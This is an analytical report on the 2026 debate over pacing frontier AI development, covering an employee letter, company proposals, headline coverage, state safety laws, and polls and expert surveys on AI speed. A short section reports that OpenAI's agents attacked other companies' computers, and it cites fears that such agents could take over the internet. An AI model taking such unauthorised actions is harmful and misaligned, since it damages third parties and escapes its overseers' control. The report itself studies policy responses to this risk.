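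The signatories' comments suggest that they disagreed about speed. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down for humanity to survive. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and, addressing accelerationist followers, promised to fight a permanent pause. Ana and Ben, who expected opposite results from the same safety test, could both have signed this letter.

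*Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded 1,134 signatories to the letter on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 by 2 August. About 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. Senior people signed more readily than the average employee, among them Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was missing.

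On the first day 267 people, nearly a quarter of the total, signed anonymously. Some may have feared the label "doomer", and others may have worried about their employer or their privacy. Signing anonymously let them support a conditional position without anyone classifying them.

### From an option to a slowdown

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter he had signed. He wanted companies to start slowing down, so a journalist who reported that he was calling for a slowdown would have been right about his essay but wrong about the letter. He proposed three steps:

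- *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because the law restricts agreements between competitors.
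- *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and to verify that everyone complies.

Only the first step binds Anthropic, which adopted it without waiting for its competitors. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, so the pace depends on meeting that condition.

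Sam Altman replied the same day that he agreed, and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Reece (2026) noted this with some surprise in *Pacing the frontier*, since the two men rarely agree. Altman has also said that pacing does not mean stopping, according to Kanchwala in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to independent tests and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.

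Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment. It also postponed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Amodei again rejected a pause, but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would convince the company.

OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*, hours later. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures grows.

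OpenAI's conditional proposal is more about how capable AI becomes than how fast it is developed. A company could race to the capability limit and then wait there. Agreeing on the limit will be hard, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had taken employees through three pacing proposals under discussion in the industry.

### How four headlines described the letter

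A small comparison of headlines shows where readers could miss the letter's condition. The headlines come from four reports found in one web search for the letter's title, excluding blogs and news aggregators: Fortune's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026); MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026); Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026); and Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

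One coder checked two things about each headline and about the opening text below it: whether a reader could tell that the employees wanted tools or a plan, and whether a reader could tell that any slowdown would happen only if it became necessary.

| Report | What the headline says they want | Tools or plan in headline | "Only if necessary" in headline | Tools or plan in opening | "Only if necessary" in opening |
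|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan | Help building "an AI slowdown plan" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| MLex | "Pacing" of development | No | No | Yes | No |
| Le360 | That the government "deliberately pace" development | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Notebookcheck | That Washington slow AI down | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Of the four headlines, one mentioned the request for tools and none mentioned the condition. All four articles mentioned the tools, and three mentioned the condition. Anyone who read only the headlines would therefore have misunderstood the letter, though reading a paragraph further would mostly have corrected this.

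Four headlines can't represent the whole press, and a second coder might judge them differently because, for example, the words "deliberately pace" come from the letter. The drafters also made the condition easy to leave out, because they put "may need the option" in one sentence and their request in another. MLex's editors quoted the request accurately but left out the condition.

None of the four headlines contains "doomer", "decel" or "accelerationist". The most likely reason they omit the condition is lack of space, which would also affect a headline about a union threatening to strike if pay talks fail. A researcher who blamed the accelerate-or-decelerate framing would have to show that headlines about AI omit conditions more often than headlines about strikes.

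Coverage of the November proposals was also uneven. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) first wrote that Anthropic was holding off releasing its next model, and explained only later that it had delayed pretraining. The article includes Altman's call to continue building smarter AI, but its headline does not. A Reuters headline, quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, was more precise. It described a "speed limit" on AI improving itself, so readers could tell that Amodei wanted to restrict one use of AI.

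### Who should set the pace

David Sacks accepted that companies might restrain themselves voluntarily, but opposed a framework that would govern the pace. Bernie Sanders went further than Amodei and asked for a pause and a ban. On a scale from slow to fast, Sacks and Sanders are at opposite ends, with Amodei in between, but this leaves out that Sacks was objecting to compulsion. He could accept the speed Amodei wants if the companies chose it themselves.

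Conservative editors were ruder. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) quoted Amodei's sentence about slowing down, called him an effective altruist, and told him to "shut up and dribble", a taunt that Americans usually aim at athletes who talk about politics.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a more serious criticism. He hardly disputes the need to slow down, but asks why AI companies should design their own regulation. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public. Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would cost its competitors more than it would cost Anthropic. Critics call this regulatory capture, because the companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

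Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it, under threat of large fines. Karpf expects that an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the person at the next desk would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earned as much as the employees, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

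Amodei answers part of this in his second essay. He would make embedded evaluators compulsory and have the government or testers it licenses examine the models. He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one weak national law and protection from lawsuits.

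It still matters who would pay the evaluators, and Karpf has good reason to expect companies to revise their promises. Seven months before Amodei's first essay, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Investors don't seem to have thought the new commitments very costly. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of the 14-day wait and the delayed training.

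### Soares's case for plain demands

Nate Soares works at MIRI, which wants an international "off switch" for AI. He was glad the letter existed but thought its careful wording hid the danger. He went through it clause by clause in a response that Mowshowitz quotes.

The letter begins by saying that AI could create a much better future, but that this is not guaranteed. Soares considers that a strange way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether AI has a 2–20% or a 90% chance of destroying civilisation. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by saying that the bridge could improve people's commutes.

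Soares also objects to the phrase "emerging risks". He suspects readers will think of AI models that break into other companies' computers, while many signatories mean machines that could replace humanity. When the signatories mention "security measures" and "oversight", they suggest ordinary precautions would work, but he doubts they would once AI can improve itself. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

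That sentence is also conditional, because Soares kept "may need the option" and changed what the option was for. His complaint is therefore that the danger and the remedy were described too mildly, and someone who agrees with him could still want a rule based on a test.

Mowshowitz prefers Soares's sentence but defends the drafters' choice. He thinks that many people would not have signed a letter containing the word "stop", and that the drafters were deliberately vague about the risks so that people with different fears could sign. Security measures may not be sufficient, but people who agree that they are necessary have taken a first step. A letter from over a thousand insiders also gives officials a reason to act that a more candid letter from the usual campaigners would not.

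Nobody circulated a version with "stop", so we can't know how many signatures it would have lost. Even if Mowshowitz is right about the number, Soares could reply that experts who believe the danger is grave owe the public a clear warning, even an unpopular one.

The vague word also led at least one reader to expect a larger slowdown than Amodei described in November, when he put numbers on it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he revised his estimate of the proposed speed to 85. He thinks the driver needs to stop.

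Lifland estimated how long such measures would delay AI development. If companies waited 60 to 90 days on every improved model from January 2027, he expects the full automation of AI research to come about two months later. A 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. His estimates come from a model and are uncertain, but they suggest that people can support "pacing" while imagining delays that differ by years.

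Lifland also criticises the condition in Amodei's plan, which would block models that become too capable without matching improvements in safety. He thinks researchers aren't yet good enough at assessing risk to settle such cases, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to make the decision.

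People who want a stop also attach conditions that their critics overlook. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Scott Alexander attacked a crude version of the idea that one company should stop by itself. In Irving's version, the company moves its researchers to safety work and products, and resumes training if its competitors don't stop too. Alexander is neither an accelerationist nor part of an AI company, so the accelerate-or-decelerate framing can't be the only reason people overlook each other's conditions.

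### What became a rule or a commitment

On 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI. The leaders promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories included SpaceX and Nvidia. AFP had placed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in the go-faster camp.

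The Accord is voluntary. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice-President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering turning the Accord into binding regulation.

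Officials have since added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If a company misses these deadlines, the public can at least see that it broke a promise.

State laws go further because companies must obey them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies only to frontier developers with more than $500 million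 in annual revenue, so it exempts the small start-ups Garry Tan was worried about. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
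| Published safety frameworks and incident reports | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in January | Yes |
| Annual independent audits | Illinois, from 2028 | Yes |
| Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Due at six companies by 31 December | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic, promised by OpenAI | No |
| A wait before new models help build later ones | 14 days at Anthropic | No |
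| Government power to block a dangerous model | Amodei's proposal | No |
| Tools for an international slowdown | The employees' request | No |

The employees' letter can't have caused the state laws. California's governor signed SB 53 in 2025, New York's signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois's signed SB 315 in July 2026, after months of work in the legislature. Legislators passed all three while "doomer" and "decel" were in common use, so the labels did not prevent them from agreeing on safety rules.

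The laws are also weaker than the conditional positions they resemble. A developer that must publish a safety framework may promise in it to stop after a failed test, but no requirement in the table forces it to make that promise. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to withhold dangerous models.

International coordination has made the least progress. When Trump announced the Accord, he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). His administration did take steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help the two governments talk during an emergency, but they couldn't use it to check whether anyone had slowed down.

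### The summer's security incidents

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on other companies one week before the employees published their letter. Axios calls Altman a leading proponent of acceleration, yet he said the attack was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause its training. He later said that companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

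Mowshowitz also changed his mind. Before the attack, he would have called it premature to force companies to slow down, though he already wanted any company that failed safety requirements to stop training. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to halt until it fixed its problems. His condition for stopping was the same, but he had new evidence that a company might have failed the requirements.

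Amodei gave the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, so he thought people could easily dismiss it. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which would have worried him even without the attack.

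The attack probably made it easier for executives and officials to support existing proposals, as Three Mile Island did for critics of nuclear power. People who had warned of such an event no longer needed to argue that it was possible. But the attack can't explain everything that followed. The employees did not mention it in their letter, and Anthropic justified its endorsement with its own research on recursive self-improvement from the month before. The three state laws were mostly finished before the attack.

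### Lost conditions and policy gains

The headlines don't seem to have hurt the campaign much. The letter gained about 190 signatures in the five days after it appeared, although employees of AI companies probably read the letter itself rather than the headlines. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but in 2026 it endorsed the letter and then proposed limits of its own. Such gains should be rare if the accelerate-or-decelerate frame crowds out conditional positions.

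The gains are mostly in measures that a company can adopt at almost any speed. Accelerationists can accept an audit or a published framework because neither has to delay the next model, and Basu's summary of the Accord begins with "Press ahead". A position like Ana and Ben's is conditional because it includes the power to stop a model after a bad result, and no American government had adopted that power by early December. Someone who believes in crowding out could argue that the debate left no room for it, even though audits and published frameworks got through.

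Cost explains the same pattern at least as well, since a company forced to stop could lose its lead and billions of dollars, whereas an audit costs it little. Sacks's position also suggests that the main obstacle was opposition to compulsion, because he would let companies slow down voluntarily. The proposals of 2026 were also only a few months old.

A bill in the new Congress could help to separate these explanations if it included Amodei's proposed power to block a dangerous model. Opponents might object to the proposal itself, citing its expense, unreliable tests or the power it gives officials. But if they mostly called it a pause, and members who had supported the condition dropped it for that reason, the case for crowding out would be much stronger.

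## What people answer when offered more than two options

Nearly two-thirds of Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and fewer than one in ten say too slowly. But most such polls offer only answers ranging from slow to fast, and the results change a good deal when pollsters add a condition such as mandatory safety standards.

### Polls on the speed of AI

A polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% called AI's development "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76% answered "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

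The Pew Research Center, a non-profit funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% at about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. The Associated Press figures include almost no one who was unsure, so some of the people who told its interviewers "about right" may have had no opinion.

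The answer "too fast" also doesn't show what people want done. Someone who gives it might want only better rules for schools. People can worry about AI without minding its speed. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican, told the Associated Press that people would overuse AI and that it could make them lazy, but added that "the speed doesn't really bother me".

Polls have found more support for slowing AI development than agreement that it is too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of advanced AI, 72% preferred to slow it down. In another of the institute's results, reported by TIME, 82% preferred slowing down to account for the risk of an accidental catastrophe. The questions went to different samples, so wording may not explain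 the whole difference.

### When one of the choices is a safety standard

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between two approaches at a time. One approach would leave developers unregulated and hold users responsible for illegal activity. A second would ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. A third would require companies to adopt safety and security measures, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control.

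| Choice offered | Ban | Standards | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | not offered | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or standards | 21% | 66% | not offered | 13% |
| Standards or no regulation | not offered | 78% | 8% | 14% |

At least 42% of voters must have chosen the ban in the first question but not in the second, so a reporter who saw only the first row would mistakenly conclude that most voters want a ban. The standards beat each alternative in a direct contest, as the conditional law did in the invented legislature. Support for banning a local data centre also depended on the alternative, falling from 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules to 38% when it was one with guardrails.

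The "ban" was also conditional, since it would end once research had proved the systems safe. Voters were choosing between two conditional positions, and by about three to one they preferred letting companies build under rules to making them wait for proof of safety.

The percentages are somewhat uncertain because the institute recruited people from online panels that anyone can join. It found that concern about AI rises with age, from 41% of voters under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a University of Pennsylvania survey based on random sampling, found that 47% of adults under 30 expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The two surveys asked different questions, but Pew also found younger adults more pessimistic, so the institute's panels may represent young people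 badly. The 42-point drop is much too large for any such bias to explain, since the same sample answered both questions.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published a poll that found more support for stopping. Its pollster, Bryson Gillette, surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they could prove it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Bryson Gillette's full report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 30% answered "never", so about 34% wanted developers to wait for proof. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

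For AI that matches human experts, 17% said never and 40% set the condition. Many more people rejected the more powerful AI outright. Respondents had read a description of superhuman AI saying that many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. This may have alarmed people who had never thought about the subject, but they could hardly have answered without some description.

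*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project. The project, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wants the United States to stay ahead in technology. In the survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Many Americans evidently want both safety rules and a lead over other countries, so neither "accelerationist" nor "decel" describes them.

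Mentioning China weakens the preference for caution without reversing it. Former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's polling project, America's New Majority Project, asked the same question twice in 2024. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after people considered the threat of Chinese leadership, but 50% still preferred limits. In a Fox News poll of registered voters (Balara, 2025), eight in ten favoured a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 a majority of voters chose stricter rules even if that might cede the lead.

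### Conditions that almost nobody refuses

Some of the largest majorities in these polls may be the least informative. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". It is hard to think of a reason to say no when the question doesn't mention who judges the proof, how strong it must be, or what people would give up while they waited.

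Suppose 100 voters all agree that companies should release a model only if it is safe. Sixty would accept a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, and forty would accept at most one in a million. If testers estimate the chance at one in 100,000, the sixty will want to release the model and the forty will want to block it. A poll that asked only whether a model should be safe before release would not show this disagreement.

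In an AI Policy Institute survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 66% preferred standards to a ban that would last until research proves stronger systems safe. At least 48% must have given both answers. They may have reasoned that a system can be stronger than today's without being smarter than people, or they may have agreed with whatever sounded prudent, as people often do when a pollster reads them one statement at a time.

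Bryson Gillette's results make the second explanation more plausible. Respondents rated several approaches to AI separately. Among those who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported slow, heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

Support also shrinks when pollsters specify who would do the testing. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 71% supported mandatory safety testing before release, but 59% supported national-security testing by the federal government. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to do it. People could choose more than one, so these groups overlap, but whichever one did the testing, a large minority would evidently distrust the results.

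Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% of adults supported independent review of the most powerful systems before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. The second result is better evidence of support for a conditional position because the question specifies who could stop a model, although it doesn't define "risky".

### How far apart the parties are

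Until recently, Republicans were, if anything, more worried about AI than Democrats. TIME reported in 2024 that 80% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats wanted policy to keep AI from quickly reaching superhuman ability. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about AI. The figure for Democrats was 31% in 2021.

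The polls of 2026 suggest that Democrats have become the more worried party, but the size of the gap depends on the question.

| Answer | Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
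| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall | 2025 | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| The most powerful AI needs a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |

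In polls for *The Economist*, YouGov asked about speed twice in one summer. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly", a gap of 5 points (YouGov, 2026). In late July, 68% and 56% said so, a gap of 12 points. If each poll included about 500 supporters of each party, the 7-point change would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so it could be due to chance. The 22-point gap in the Associated Press's September poll may continue the same trend, or may reflect a different sample and question. One or two more YouGov polls should settle which.

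Many people probably judge "the government" by who runs it, which may be one reason for the shift. Pew found that in 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. People probably react the same way when asked whether the government has done enough. The gap between the parties is smaller when people judge an off switch, which is not tied to any politician.

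Majorities in both parties can agree even when the gap between the parties is large. In that spring survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little, which led a researcher at the Annenberg Public Policy Center to say that "the demand for regulation is not a partisan issue". A Republican legislator could still read 53% as permission to do nothing, but a Democratic legislator could not read 77% that way.

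Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans care more about economic growth and competing with China, while Democrats care more about environmental harm. Similar shares of both want AI to stay under human control. Neither party has persuaded the public that it would handle AI better, and 39% of adults trust neither.

### What AI researchers answer

The largest survey of researchers found no division into two camps on speed. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. They asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About four-fifths chose one of the three middle options, with 30% choosing somewhat slower, 27% the current speed and 23% somewhat faster. About 5% chose much slower and 16% much faster.

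About 70% of the researchers also wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Since about 38% wanted faster progress, at least 8% apparently wanted both, which is a differential position. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. The researchers answered in late 2023, and the events of 2026 may have changed many of their minds.

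Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, did find two clusters, one that viewed AI as a controllable tool and another that viewed it as an uncontrollable agent. Yet 78% of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so their views on what to do apparently did not split along the same lines.

### Eight weeks of argument between worried and unworried experts

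The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried to find out why well-informed people disagree so much about AI risk. It recruited 22 people for an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find where they disagree. Half were specialists worried about AI, and half were sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. In 2023 they spent eight weeks reading and discussing each other's arguments. They also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

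The table shows each group's median estimate from the resulting report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

| Estimate | Worried group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI severely harms humanity within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Two months of discussion barely changed either group's views. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would discover before 2030 that an AI could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The groups agreed much more closely when the question covered the next thousand years and included severe harm short of extinction. The sceptics mostly thought that trouble would come slowly enough for people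 to respond, and that such an extraordinary claim about this century needed stronger evidence.

The institute picked these people because they disagreed, so their estimates can't be used to work out how many experts belong to each camp. The estimates do suggest that explaining the arguments more clearly won't bring the camps together. Like Ana and Ben, the two camps might still agree on a conditional rule, such as one about self-copying AI.

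### Forecasts and causes more than values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar conclusion without bringing people together. They used AI models to extract arguments from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between 2018 and 2026, in which scientists and executives talk at length. The models split each argument into five kinds of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about cause and effect, and values. The researchers then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed.

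Of the basic disagreements about whether AI threatens human existence, 40% concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun is optimistic and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is pessimistic, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

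Other disputes about AI had a different pattern. On jobs, nearly half of the basic disagreements were about forecasts. On AI companions, about a third were about values, since people disagreed about whether a relationship with a machine can be real. Optimists and pessimists about AI companions reached contradictory conclusions in only 26% of pairs, compared with 82% on existential risk.

Only 16 of the 209 conclusions about existential risk were neutral, which is evidence that the debate has two sides. But someone who is optimistic about extinction risk can still want safety tests, and Koçak and colleagues did not classify what speakers wanted governments to do.

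The models may also have undercounted disagreements about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both oppose extinction, but people who agree on that may still disagree about how much risk to accept for a cure for cancer. Speakers left more than 40% of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two human reviewers approved nearly all of a sample of 200 extracted arguments, which supports the accuracy of the extraction more than the accuracy of the models' classification of disagreements.

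If the finding is right, evidence could still narrow much of the dispute. But Koçak and colleagues warn that disagreements about forecasts may harden into conflicts of identity. People who have publicly called their opponents "decels" for three years will find it harder to revise their forecasts.

### Citizens who learn about AI before answering

Pollsters often question people who know little about AI, but the Program for Public Consultation (2025) at the University of Maryland briefs respondents on the technology's benefits and dangers as they take its survey. It found that 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured compulsory labels on publicly shared deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). Overall support was 80%, almost the same as in 2024. However, people who read a briefing alone do not have to answer other people's objections.

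In October 2023, Stanford researchers and Meta brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots in small online groups, with briefing material. Participants could have rejected chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, but most accepted them as long as users know about it. Meta, which helped run the event, sells chatbots. The organizers did not ask participants how fast AI should advance.

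The best evidence on hostility comes from a 2019 experiment in which James Fishkin and colleagues gathered 523 American voters for a long weekend to discuss subjects other than AI, such as immigration and taxes. On the most divisive proposals, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together. They also felt much warmer towards each other afterwards, while a control group that stayed at home changed far less. Accelerationists and doomers might respond in the same way, but these voters took part as ordinary citizens. The Forecasting Research Institute's participants had thought about AI risk for much longer, and they hardly changed their minds.

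Such exercises have had little practical effect. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The software sorted the voters into two groups, but most of the rules had support in both. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its real models. Meta and Anthropic each decided what to do with the public's answers, whereas the citizens' assembly that Landemore proposes would set the pace of AI.
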